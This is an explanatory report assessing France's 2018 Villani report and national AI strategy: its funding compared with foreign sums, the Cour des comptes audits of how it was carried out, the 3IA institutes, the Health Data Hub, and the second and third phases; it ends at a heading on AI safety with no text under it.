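# Criticisms and evaluations of the Villani report and France's first AI strategy

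## What the Villani report proposed and what the government adopted

The Villani report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), proposed a French and European policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned it, and the mathematician Cédric Villani led the small team that wrote it. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy that drew on the report, backed by about 1.5 billion euros of state money. The government has since extended the strategy twice. Critics have faulted its budget, its execution and its attention to the dangers of AI.

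In 2018 Villani sat in parliament for Macron's party, La République En Marche, according to Inquirer Technology's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). He was also first vice-president of the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, which had published its own AI report a year earlier. His mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, six months instead of the planned four. The team included a senior researcher from Inria, the national computer science institute, several staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. They heard from hundreds of experts and collected ideas from the public through an online platform. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018), the record of a hearing held a week after the announcement, Villani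 told his colleagues that the extra two months had let the team work fairly closely with the government before the strategy came out.

### What the report proposed

Villani argued that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value of the systems it transforms and would also control those systems. The United States and China were investing far more than Europe, and he thought France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects. In his view, market forces alone would not restore their independence, so the state had to act, preferably with the rest of Europe. He thought France could build on its existing strengths, notably its mathematicians, its large public databases and a few industries in which the state already plays a big part, and that a "European Google" was not required.

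The first and longest of the report's six parts, on the economy, deals with data and the choice of priority sectors. The Villani mission observed in its summary that a few very large operators reaped most of the benefit from data. It proposed treating data as a common good. Companies would pool some of their data, with the state as a trusted third party, and public authorities could in some cases force holders of data of public interest to open it up.

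The mission also recommended concentrating effort on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Each would get a shared platform on which researchers, companies and public bodies could find data, software and computing power. Villani justified this to parliament by saying that, without a push from the state, holders of data in these fields would continue to keep it to themselves.

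The second part, on research, is a response to the brain drain to American technology companies. The mission wanted a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes inside universities, with very little paperwork and large salary top-ups. Villani spoke of four to six institutes. The mission also proposed a supercomputer designed for AI and at least doubling the pay of public researchers at the start of their careers.

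Villani called the third part, on work, the vaguest, because economists who start from different assumptions reach different forecasts. In response, the mission proposed a permanent public laboratory to forecast changes in jobs and test training schemes on the workers most exposed to automation. It also set a target of tripling the number of people trained in AI in France within three years.

On ecology, the mission proposed a public platform for assessing the environmental impact of digital products, with a simple calculator so that anyone could compare them. The ethics part, which concerns algorithms already in daily use, proposed a corps of certified public experts who could audit algorithms and databases, for instance during a court case, and an independent national ethics committee. The most concrete proposal in the last part, on inclusion, was a target of 40% women among students of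 digital subjects by 2020.

These proposals differ in how easily they can be checked and in who could carry them out. Anyone can check whether the state bought a supercomputer. Other proposals depended on people whom the French government does not command, such as the suggestion that industries negotiate over who should pay for retraining when the profits from automation go to companies with few employees. The mission thought the International Labour Organization might organise trials of this idea. Any count of how many recommendations the government "implemented" therefore adds up items of unequal size and difficulty.

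### What Macron announced

Macron presented the strategy, under the name "AI for Humanity", at the Collège de France in Paris, at the same event at which Villani presented the report. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an audit of the whole policy, the announcement had four axes:

- research and higher education in AI;
- the opening of data;
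- support for the priority economic sectors that AI would affect most;
- an ethical framework for AI.

The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press kit from that November, puts public funding at 1.5 billion euros over the five-year presidential term. Nearly 400 million of this was for calls for projects and challenges meant to produce breakthrough innovations. Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018) adds 500 million euros expected from private sources. Most of the public money came from existing programmes and funds, so the government could make announcements quickly without creating new schemes.

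Much of the report went into the strategy almost unchanged. Macron announced a network of research institutes in four or five places, under a national programme that Inria would coordinate. The state then selected four, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and called them 3IA institutes. It also bought a supercomputer, named Jean Zay, and created the post of national coordinator that the mission had asked for. Bertrand Pailhès, who held the post, appeared before parliament in September 2019. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), Villani said his report had by then become a large, colour-coded Excel table of about sixty lines, which Pailhès kept up to date.

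But the government also scaled back or changed some proposals. The mission wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI, while the government aimed to double the number of students. The mission had asked for higher salaries for young researchers in general, but the research plan of November 2018 instead funded a limited number of professorial chairs and doctoral contracts. The mission also wanted an independent ethics committee with a basis in law. Pailhès instead described an eighteen-month pilot inside the existing national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, starting with driverless vehicles, medical diagnosis and conversational agents. None of the four axes was devoted to the parts of the report on work, ecology or inclusion. Macron also proposed a world body of AI experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, an idea that Villani, addressing parliament, credited to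 the President's speech.

A fault in either the report or the strategy is not necessarily a fault in the other. The mission's summary contains no overall budget, so if 1.5 billion euros was too little, that is a criticism of the government. So is slow execution. The Cour des comptes judged that about a third of the mission's recommendations were still largely untouched in 2025, but this is little evidence of whether they were good recommendations. The government was free to add what Villani had left out, as it did with the world body of experts, so a gap in both documents counts against both. The report and the strategy cannot be judged entirely separately, however, because the mission worked closely with the government while the strategy was taking shape.

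### The three phases

The government has run the strategy in three phases, and "France's first AI strategy" means the first of them.

| Phase | Announced | Central aim |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2018–2022 | March 2018 | Strengthen AI research |
| Second, 2023–2025 | November 2021 | Spread AI through the economy |
| Third, from 2025 | February 2025 | Among other things, speed up the use of AI in companies |

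Sources differ on when the second phase began. The Ministère de la Culture dates its launch to 2022, while the Cour des comptes puts most of its execution in 2023 and after. The state financed it through France 2030, a 54-billion-euro investment plan. ChatGPT came out after the phase was announced but before most of it was carried out, and the government moved money towards generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which its 2021 plans had not anticipated. Macron announced the third phase at the AI summit in Paris, and the government filled in the details over the following months.

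Criticisms of the 2018 strategy may no longer apply to the 2025 one, and any success in 2025 may have little to do with decisions made in 2018.

### Who has judged the strategy

*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's press kit for the third phase, credits the strategy with making France a "champion" of AI. This is weak evidence because the government is evaluating its own policy. The Cour des comptes provides better evidence.

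The Cour, France's national audit court, examines public spending and policies. Its members have a legal status that protects their independence from the government. At least three magistrates deliberate on each draft, and one of them, the counter-rapporteur, checks the quality of the work. The Cour must also send its findings to the administrations it has audited and take their replies into account before it settles on a final text. It then prints replies in an annex. The Cour can still make mistakes, but ministries have a chance to object to figures they think are wrong.

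The Cour des comptes has examined the strategy twice. Its April 2023 report covered only research and higher education in the first phase, which were the largest part of the policy but far from all of it. The 2023 findings therefore do not extend to areas such as defence or employee training. The November 2025 report updated that work, covered both completed phases and looked ahead to the third. For this second report, the auditors investigated about twenty bodies and interviewed about fifty people between March and May 2025, then held hearings in September.

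The other body that critics often cite is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which published "IA : notre ambition pour la France" in March 2024. Its chairs, Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, presented its conclusions to parliament that month (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The Commission proposed an action plan with six main lines, starting with a programme to train the population. It estimated that the plan would cost 5 billion euros of public investment a year for five years.

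Unlike an audit, the Commission's call for much more money was an informed opinion about what France would need from 2024 on, after the arrival of generative AI. It cannot by itself show that the 2018 budget was a mistake when Macron announced it. The Commission's report is most useful as a list of what a group of specialists thought was still missing six years after the Villani report.

### Programmed, committed and paid

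Much of the argument over the strategy is about sums of money, and the same scheme can have three correct figures: the amounts programmed, committed and paid. Suppose the state sets aside 10 million euros in its budget for AI professorships. That amount is programmed. If the funding agency then signs contracts with universities for 8 million, the state owes them that amount, and it is committed. If the agency transfers 2 million in the first year, that amount is paid. A minister may therefore cite 10 million, an auditor 8 million and a university 2 million for the same scheme.

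The 1.5 billion euros announced in March 2018 was planned spending. *Intelligence artificielle*, a set of slides that Pailhès presented for DINSIC, the state's digital directorate, describes the money as "planned" for 2018–2022. According to the Cour des comptes, the state programmed 1,527 million euros for the first phase and committed 1,272 million. Payments under some of the schemes continued until 2025, well after the phase had formally ended.

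The total also masks differences between areas. The state planned to spend 128 million euros on higher education below doctoral level but committed none of it, while research received more than planned. The Cour gives all these figures as approximations because the ministries in charge had not kept rigorous records and had great difficulty reconstructing them.

### The criticisms

One criticism is that the strategy had too little money to give France a serious place in AI. Novinite's *France Allocates EUR 1.5 billion to Develop Artificial Intelligence* compared the spending to "a drop in the ocean" when the strategy was announced. Another criticism is that the state carried out the strategy slowly and incompletely, so much of what Villani proposed and Macron announced never reached the companies, schools and public offices it was meant for. Critics also object that the strategy paid little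 attention to AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control.

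## Was the funding too small?

Critics compared the 2018 budget with much larger foreign sums. The week after Villani handed in his report, European Scientist, an online publication, compared France's 1.5 billion euros with the 13 billion that China would have invested in AI between 2016 and 2019. It also cited the 15 billion dollars that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had promised. The worry is that researchers, chips and data-centre capacity trade on a world market, so a country that spends a tenth of what its rivals spend may lose its best people to them and then pay to use what those people build.

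These sums measure different things. European Scientist gave no source for the Chinese figure and did not separate public from private money. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the English edition of its March 2024 report, gives firmer numbers for the United States. They come from the OECD and cover venture capital, which is money invested in young, risky companies.

| Sum | Whose money | Period | Planned or spent |
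|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1.5 billion euros | Public | 2018–2022 | Planned |
| China, 13 billion euros | Unclear | 2016–2019 | Partly a forecast |
| Alibaba, 15 billion dollars | Private | Several years | Planned |
| Venture capital in the US, 56.8 billion dollars | Private | 2022 alone | Invested |
| Venture capital in France, 2.8 billion dollars | Private | 2022 alone | Invested |

The table's only like-for-like comparison is between the two venture capital figures. American investors put in 20 times as much as investors in France, but this comparison doesn't measure the state's budget.

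### Ezratty's critique

The technology blogger Olivier Ezratty reviewed the report at length, and mostly unfavourably, in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani* (Opinions Libres, 2018). He granted that the French sums looked ridiculous beside Alibaba's, but he thought the comparison was misleading. Much of Alibaba's money was a reserve for buying other companies, and Alibaba planned to hire only 100 AI researchers. Such announcements also combine product development with basic research, and he estimated that the largest digital companies employ at least 25 developers for every researcher.

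Ezratty thought it unreasonable to expect a state to invest as much as giant private companies do. He preferred to compare France with other European governments, and found Macron's announcements respectable by comparison. Britain's Alan Turing Institute, for instance, had 67 million pounds over five years. He added that good French projects generally found funding and that money was not very scarce.

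His main complaint was about industry. By his count, 113 of the report's 135 proposals dealt with the use of AI, or the market for it, inside France. He thought it almost impossible to build a world leader in digital technology without a large, uniform home market. American and Chinese companies have one, but France is too small and Europe too fragmented to offer the same to French companies. He therefore wanted the state to help start-ups sell abroad, starting with the United States. At the launch event, Antoine Petit, the head of the national research centre CNRS, voiced a related fear that France might specialise in ethics while the Americans and Chinese specialised in business.

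One of the most detailed critics of 2018 did not think the budget was the main problem. But he was writing more than four years before ChatGPT, when a small team could still do leading work with modest computing power. His judgement that money was not scarce is less convincing today than his remarks about the home market.

### What the budget was for, and what it leaves out

The best defence of the 2018 budget is that it had a narrower aim than competing with Alibaba or Google. The government wanted to keep researchers in France, gather them in a few strong centres and work with the rest of Europe. The Cour des comptes concluded in 2023 that prioritising research had kept France from dropping out of the field, which was roughly the budget's aim.

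The European part of this defence is weaker. Engineers' support for users of the Jean Zay supercomputer helped inspire the European Commission's later "AI Factories". But the Cour also found that France had struggled to link its strategy to Europe's beyond seeking joint funding, and that this hindered a long-term view.

Defenders can also point out that the strategy's budget understates what the state spent on AI. For example, the national research agency has provided 340 million euros to 720 AI projects since 2018 through its general calls for proposals, and none of that money counts towards the strategy's budget. The Cour also reports an estimate that the state had committed 3.4 billion euros to AI across all of France 2030 by the end of 2024.

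The 3.4 billion euro figure is weak evidence that the first phase was well funded, because it includes money for the strategy's second phase and Macron announced France 2030 only in October 2021. Adding the research agency's 340 million to the original 1.5 billion gives a total of less than 2 billion euros. Public funding was larger than the headline 1.5 billion, but probably not several times larger.

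### The AI Commission's plan

In March 2024 a government-appointed group asked for 5 billion euros a year for five years. That total of 25 billion is about 17 times the 2018 plan, though the items in the group's costed list add up to 27 billion, or 18 times. The table below sorts both plans into the same broad categories, using the Cour's figures for what the state first programmed in 2018.

| Purpose | 2018 plan | AI Commission's plan |
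|---|---|---|
| Research, training and public awareness | 0.57 billion euros | 2.6 billion euros |
| Public services, including health data | 0.15 billion | 9.5 billion |
| Industry and the wider economy | 0.39 billion | 15.0 billion |
| Defence and security | 0.41 billion | No separate line |
| Governance of AI | No separate line | 0.3 billion |
| Total | 1.5 billion | 27 billion |

The largest item in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's plan is 7.7 billion euros for a European AI chip industry. The 2018 strategy had nothing comparable. Ezratty pointed out at the time that the Villani report explained clearly why chips mattered but then proposed a supercomputer, which would probably run on American chips. The next largest item, 5.5 billion euros, would pay for digital technology across the public services, and hospitals and schools would get another 4 billion between them.

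Much of the difference between the totals therefore comes from scope. Removing chips and public services from the Commission's plan leaves about 10 billion euros, while removing public services and defence from the 2018 plan leaves just under 1 billion. The ratio is then a little over ten to one, which is still a very large gap and fairer support for the critics than a ratio of 17 or 18.

Some of the Commission's fifteen members had a stake in whether the funding was judged too small. Arthur Mensch, for instance, runs Mistral, the best-known French developer of language models. The members served in a personal capacity, and the recommendations needed the support of a majority that also included academics and a trade unionist, but experts seldom conclude that their own field needs less money.

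The government did not accept the scale of the plan. According to the Cour, it announced far less for the third phase than for the first two, in which the state committed 250 to 280 million euros a year. The government announced 25 million euros for new kinds of chips and the software that links them to applications, although a separate electronics programme also supports chipmakers.

### What the money bought

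Computing power provides the clearest evidence that the first phase was underfunded. When France's Jean Zay supercomputer opened in 2019, it had a peak speed of 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion calculations per second). Summit and Sierra in the United States ran at 200 and 125, and Piz Daint in Switzerland at 25. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how well a machine trains AI models, and all three foreign machines also served other kinds of science. But Switzerland has about an eighth of France's population, so country size cannot explain why France's computer was slower.

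The state enlarged Jean Zay in stages, to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022 and later to 126. Each time, users still asked for more computing time than the machine could supply. After the latest extension, the Cour put demand at more than five times the supply. That extension more than tripled the machine's speed for 45 million euros, a small sum compared with the strategy's budget. The same money would have bought less computing power in 2019, when chips were less efficient, but researchers could probably have used a bigger machine even then.

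Ezratty predicted that the supercomputer would be out of date on the day it entered service, and it did start behind. But the queue of users suggests that it was still far better than having no machine. Teams doing open research could use it for free instead of renting capacity from an American cloud company.

A larger machine, Alice Recoque, is due by the end of 2026, with European co-funding. France hopes to raise its public computing capacity to 1.2 exaflop/s, or 1,200 petaflop/s, about six times the present level.

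BLOOM, a language model developed by a large research project called BigScience, is a harder case to interpret. The Cour considers its performance similar to that of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. It calls the two models contemporaries, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and BLOOM came out in 2022. Still, a publicly supported project had built a model of the same general kind as OpenAI's a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and no comparable product followed.

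The Cour blames a lack of strong leadership that could have brought together a group of companies and enough finance to match the opportunity. On this account, the public budget was large enough to produce the science, but France lacked an organisation ready to spend heavily on turning a research model into a product, as OpenAI did with its investors' money. A bigger research budget might have improved BLOOM but would not by itself have created a company.

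International rankings seem at first to contradict the critics. France rose from 13th place in the Global AI Index in September 2024 to 5th in September 2025. Stanford University ranked it 5th for research, training and infrastructure in 2021 and 3rd in 2023. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-largest number in the world.

The rise in the Global AI Index is weak evidence about the first phase. A country's research base does not change enough in twelve months to explain a jump of eight places, so recent private investment or changes in how the index weights its components are more likely causes than decisions taken in 2018. A rank also doesn't show how far behind the leader a country is. The Stanford result matches the strategy more closely because it covers the areas where the state spent most and the years when the money was arriving.

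French companies have also done better than the 2018 critics might have expected. At the start of 2023, France had one company working on generative models, and within months it had about ten. Several rankings now place France first in Europe for generative AI, ahead of the United Kingdom. The Cour specifies that this is a success on a European scale and excludes the United States and China from the comparison.

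### Public money or private capital

Public money can explain only a small part of this growth. The state's main scheme for generative AI had a budget of 58 million euros and had paid out 9 million by June 2025, while French AI start-ups raised nearly 2 billion euros in 2024 alone. Private investment also grew during the first phase. According to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, venture capital for AI in France rose from 0.6 billion dollars in 2018 to 2.8 billion in 2022. By 2022 it was about ten times what the state was committing each year.

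The strategy may have helped attract this capital by training people and making France more visible. Ezratty thought the foreign laboratories that announced French offices in 2018, including Google DeepMind and Samsung, could draw in money and encourage start-ups, but he warned that they would also raise salary costs for local companies. Nobody has measured how much of the later investment would have come anyway. The Cour could not establish how much private money had gone into the first phase, because the announced figures were not based on a rigorous method.

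France had much less capital for companies that had already started to grow. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission found that European funds rarely invest more than 30 million euros at a time, while some AI companies need hundreds of millions or even billions. The Cour describes Europe's shallow venture capital market as a structural limit that goes beyond AI policy. It adds that in the United States, large technology companies have done even more than venture capitalists to finance the growth of AI, and Europe has no companies of that kind.

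To remedy this, the Commission proposed changing the taxation of life insurance, a very common form of saving in France, so that more of the money would reach innovative companies. It also proposed a "France & AI" fund of 10 billion euros, with 7 billion from companies and 3 billion from the state. The government adopted neither proposal, but in February 2025 it announced that Bpifrance, the public investment bank, would support the sector with the same sum by 2029. The designs differ, however, because the Commission hoped to draw in large French companies, which would have contributed around 25 million euros each if all 250 had taken part, and wanted business data to be pooled for some digital projects.

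The Cour believes that state purchases from French AI companies are more efficient than grants, and says that France has used this method very little compared with other countries. In 2018, by contrast, Ezratty called the state's role as a customer the most dangerous trap for French start-ups, because selling to it is slow and ties them to the home market. Both could be right, since a public contract can keep a young company alive while doing little to help it learn to sell abroad.

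The government has since turned to private investors on a much larger scale. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, most of it private and much of it for data centres. This is over 70 times the 2018 plan, but the total consists of pledges, and investors can delay or shrink a project, which a state cannot do once it has signed a contract. In November 2025 the Cour still described the private investments as announcements. The projects it lists include a 1.4-gigawatt campus that Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund and two large AI companies plan to develop.

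In the first phase, the state owned the main AI supercomputer and let companies use it. The Cour expects this arrangement to be reversed, with private investors owning much of the new capacity and the state having to negotiate access for researchers. It sees no alternative, because the state alone cannot pay for computing on this scale.

More public money in 2018 would probably have improved French research. Users would have filled a larger supercomputer, and better pay might have brought more researchers back from abroad. The money would have been much less likely to create a rival to the American companies. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission estimated that France needed at least 5.6 billion dollars more private investment a year to match the United States in proportion to its size. Tripling the 2018 budget would have added about 600 million euros a year, roughly a tenth of that.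 French households hold a little over 6,000 billion euros in savings, 0.1% of which is four times the whole 2018 budget.

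## Was the strategy carried out? The findings of the Cour des comptes

The Cour des comptes found in two audits that the state had carried out much of the research part of the strategy and far less of the rest. The first audit, a mid-course evaluation, came out in April 2023, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre. The auditors thought that the strategy had sent a strong political signal, and that its new research centres had begun to organise a field that France had never treated as a discipline of its own. But the centres relied on four-year grants, which the Cour considered too short compared with those of similar German centres. Officials had also gradually stopped compiling the indicators that tracked progress, without replacing them.

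### Where the money went

For its second audit, in November 2025, the Cour des comptes reconstructed the first phase's spending heading by heading, in millions of euros.

| Purpose | Programmed | Committed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | +143 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | −44 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | +50 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | −276 |
| Higher education below doctorate | 128 | 0 | −128 |
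| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | −255 |

The total fell by 17%, but the allocation across areas changed much more. The economy and higher education together lost 404 million euros, while research and public services gained 193 million.

Some of the extra research money reached companies. Institutes that specialise in joint research with industry committed about 160 million euros, four times the 2018 forecast. The excess over the forecast would account for roughly 120 million of the 143 million increase. The state therefore cut its help to business by less than the economy line suggests, although joint research does little for a firm that only wants to use AI.

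The money that stayed under the economy heading had mixed results. In a dozen "AI Challenges", companies and public bodies tested AI on a problem of their own, but adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The state also funded two "grand challenges", one of them on medical diagnosis. Both lost momentum when their coordinators left, and nobody properly tracked the money or the results.

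Defence accounted for more than a quarter of the commitments, but the armed forces ministry ran that part separately, so the strategy's managers had real influence over about 900 million euros.

### What was left of Villani's list

The Cour estimated that about a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone. That estimate may be too low, because the national coordinator helped classify the recommendations and so helped assess the coordinator's own work. It may also be too high, because a recommendation could count as undone even if the government had taken some first steps.

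The first phase fell short of Villani's targets most clearly in training, although the 3IA institutes did some teaching. In October 2021 the prime minister announced a 77-million-euro research programme on digital technology and education. The state cancelled it after more than two years of preparation, which the Cour believes set back the use of AI in teaching by several years. Inria planned a single platform for adult training in digital skills but never found the money for it.

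Villani's proposal for a public laboratory on the future of work fared better. Inria and the labour ministry set up LaborIA, which studies how AI changes jobs and skills. The Cour wants the government to strengthen it.

The strategy's first phase supported 46 AI projects in government departments through a single call for projects. They included tools to spot fake online reviews and to remove names from court rulings. The Cour found the projects interesting but isolated. From 2023, the strategy had no money for AI in public services.

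### Why so much went undone

More than twenty bodies were directly involved in running the first phase, and their roles were not always clear. The national coordinator, who was supposed to make them work together, had essentially one deputy. The first coordinator worked in a service of the prime minister and left in November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the enterprise directorate of the economy ministry, to bring it closer to industry. Later coordinators therefore had to direct the work of nine ministries while based in the economy ministry, which was one of the nine.

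The first phase drew on existing funds. Each had its own rules and also paid for other things, so officials later struggled to identify which part of a general scheme belonged to the AI strategy. Without reliable accounts or indicators, they could not easily see that an area such as higher education was making no progress.

The state also relied heavily on calls for projects. Typically, the national research agency publishes a call, sets up an international jury and sends the prime minister a list of winners. It then signs contracts with them, pays them and monitors their work. This method lets outside experts compare rival bids and makes favouritism harder. The Cour objects that successive calls, each with a few years' funding, scatter research among many small efforts and discourage universities from planning ahead.

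### The 3IA institutes

The 3IA institutes show the strengths and weaknesses of this method. A jury selected four of them in April 2019. The state signed agreements with them in the summer of 2020, and they did not really start work until 2021, three years after Macron's speech. The Cour points out that research plans written in 2019 risked being out of date by then.

It also criticises the jury for focusing on the quality of each proposal and giving less weight than an investor would to the institution behind it. The jury turned down Paris-Saclay, a major research university whose campus houses the Jean Zay supercomputer.

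The institutes produced a good deal once they were running. They had 150 research chairs and signed more than a hundred partnerships with companies. Inria, which coordinated this part of the strategy and so had an interest in a good result, estimated that over four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year.

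The future of the 3IA institutes remained uncertain for years. In *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, Pradal asked the research minister about the future of the institute in Nice. The government had announced a successor scheme, the IA Clusters, in November 2021, but it committed the first money only in November 2024, two years after the candidates had submitted their bids. Bridging funds kept the existing institutes open in the meantime.

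The state eventually chose nine clusters: the four 3IA institutes and five others, including Paris-Saclay. It also cut the scheme's funding from 450 million euros over seven years to 360 million over five, although the yearly amount rose from about 64 to 72 million. The shorter period matters because the grants mostly pay for temporary staff, and a university cannot build a lasting degree course on temporary lecturers. The clusters aim to train about 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from 39,000 in 2023.

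Companies have been more willing to contribute than the state expected. The call required private co-financing of at least 20%. Toulouse only just met this threshold, but most clusters got between 33% and 48%, and Paris-Saclay and Nice exceeded 200%.

### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub was delayed for different reasons. Villani had wanted shared data platforms in priority sectors, and the hub was meant to give researchers single, secure access to the health records of everyone treated in France. The state committed about 80 million euros and set up the hub in July 2019. It opened early because of the pandemic, in April 2020, with a limited range of data.

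The managers of the health data hub stored its data on the cloud of a large American company. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, observed that the data could not legally leave the European Union. It also found that nobody could completely rule out the risk of American intelligence services requesting access. The government promised to move the hub to a European host within two years, but missed the deadline. In January 2022 it stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission for the hub to hold a copy of the main national health database, because it expected a refusal. Without that copy, the hub could do only a small part of its job.

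Researchers still had to apply separately for each project, through a procedure that can take more than six months. In July 2025 the government launched a tender for a European host, with service promised for the summer of 2026.

The Cour thinks officials fixated on where the data was stored. In its view, they never weighed the risk against the medical and economic benefits of using the records, or compared the hub's data with other sensitive data already on foreign clouds. This is a fair criticism of how they handled the problem after 2020, but the legal risk was real and patients had reason to care about it. The simplest remedy would have been to settle the hosting question before the hub opened, though there was little time to do so in the spring of 2020.

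### Did the second phase do better?

The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first. In November 2021 it announced 1.5 billion euros of state money but eventually programmed 1,055 million, nearly a third less. It had to save money across France 2030 in 2023, and also moved funds to generative AI. Spending by 30 June 2025, in millions of euros, was as follows:

| Priority | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
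|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Embedded, low-energy and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Adoption by companies | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The Cour reports a spending rate of 35%, which is the share of its commitments that the state had paid. These payments amount to 27% of the whole budget.

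Research contracts run for years, so a low payment rate doesn't prove that the state pays slowly. The IA Clusters had received 17% of their money about seven months into five-year contracts, slightly ahead of an even pace. The problem was that those contracts began three years after the announcement.

In February 2025, the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle announced that the state had invested more than 2.5 billion euros in AI research and technology since 2018. The two phases had a combined planned budget of 2.582 billion euros, but even several months after the announcement, the state had committed only about 2.1 billion. Unless the committee included other schemes, it counted planned spending as investment.

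The official aim of the second phase was to spread AI through the economy, but only 1% of the budget went directly to helping companies adopt it. The only scheme for this, IA Booster, advised small and medium-sized firms on where AI could help them. About 700 took the individual assessment and about 120 went on to the next stage. The state had cut the scheme's budget from 25 to 10 million euros, reasoning that investing in French AI start-ups would have a wider effect. The coordinator's office later judged the results mixed and doubted that one-to-one advice could reach enough firms, so a larger budget might not have changed much. People have taken up AI anyway. The Cour cites a Microsoft report that places France among the five countries where AI use is most widespread, and the Cour attributes this partly to informal channels.

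Funding the whole second phase from France 2030 made the accounts easier to follow. The Cour considered that four of its seven recommendations from 2023 had been fully carried out by 2025, and two partly. The seventh, to forecast how many AI-trained teachers and researchers France would need, had not been carried out at all.

The Cour also counts the network of researchers, founders and investors that formed around the strategy as one of its main achievements. Building this network was work that a coordinator with one deputy could do well, and the coordinator met the leading generative AI entrepreneurs, often before they had created their companies. France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, though nobody can say how many of them exist because of the strategy.

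### What the government has done since

The Cour's first recommendation in November 2025 was to replace the coordinator with a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister by the end of that year. It would have a proper team, its own budget and authority over the other bodies involved.

The government seems to have kept the old arrangement, at least at first. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the AI minister in July 2026, Valentin stated that the coordinator had left in July 2025 and a successor arrived only in March 2026. If so, the strategy had no coordinator for eight months, just as its third phase was starting. Valentin attributes this finding to the Cour, but its November 2025 report cannot have covered an appointment made the following March. Valentin also belongs to an opposition party, which is another reason to treat the claim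 with some caution.

The question was a request for a target-by-target account of both phases, including the government's aim of winning 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices such as cars) by 2025. The ministry had not replied a week later, but that is too short a time to criticise it for not replying.

The Cour also complained that the third phase, like the second, began without a thorough evaluation of what came before. An April 2026 report by three state inspectorates may fill part of that gap. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of AI in public administration, though this is only one of the areas the Cour wanted evaluated.

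Ministries had made a poor start in using AI. In February 2025 the government asked each of them for a plan to use it, with results due in June. The government never presented the results because the plans had too little in them. The state's digital directorate estimated that basic AI tools for all public employees and wider use of the ministries' most mature projects would cost around 100 million euros a year from 2026. The government had not budgeted for this when the Cour reported. Funding may have improved since then. According to Valentin, ministers announced a further 655 million euros for AI through France 2030 in June 2026 and promised all public employees an AI assistant by the end of the year.

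### A bad plan or a slow state?

A better AI strategy could avoid the delays if they came from the design of the first one, but not if they came from the way the French state funds projects.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. Under France 2030, any investment above 15 million euros needs approval from an executive committee and then from the prime minister, which takes months. Officials also held back decisions so that ministers could confirm them at yearly events such as the Vivatech trade fair. The state says in its defence that it wanted to vet projects rigorously, and the Cour accepts that this explains part of the wait, because officials sent proposals back several times for improvement.

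The Cour has found similar problems beyond AI. According to a finance committee record published by the Assemblée nationale, it told deputies that French universities and national research bodies each follow their own strategy. The national research strategy that should guide them had expired five years earlier, and the government had not renewed it, although the law requires it to.

But the same funding system sometimes worked quickly, as the schemes of the second phase show.

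| Scheme | Announced | First money committed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay extension | June 2023 | December 2023 | 6 months |
| Training for future jobs | December 2021 | June 2022 | 6 months |
| Shared tools for generative AI | June 2023 | June 2024 | 12 months |
| National AI research programme | November 2021 | October 2023 | 23 months |
| Scikit-learn software | November 2021 | February 2024 | 27 months |
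| IA Clusters | November 2021 | November 2024 | 36 months |

Calls for projects did not always cause delays. The training scheme used one and took six months, while a grant of 8 million euros for Scikit-learn, the widely used French open-source software, took more than two years. The date of the announcement made a bigger difference. Across all the schemes the Cour lists, those announced in November 2021 waited about 22 months on average, and those announced in 2023 about 9. By then ChatGPT had made AI urgent, and the later schemes were spared the budget cuts that forced officials to renegotiate the earlier ones. The faster pace may not have lasted, since a 27-million-euro scheme announced in April 2024 to speed up the use of generative AI did not choose its winners until the summer of 2025.

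The funding system explains much of the delay, although political attention could shorten it. The system explains less of what the strategy left out. The government chose to leave schools out of the second phase's budget. It also financed that phase from France 2030, a plan designed to support companies that supply technology, which left little for companies that might use it. The third phase also draws on France 2030. A secretariat under the prime minister might get signatures faster, but unless the rules change, it would still need them for every grant above 15 million euros.

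## Did the strategy neglect AI safety?

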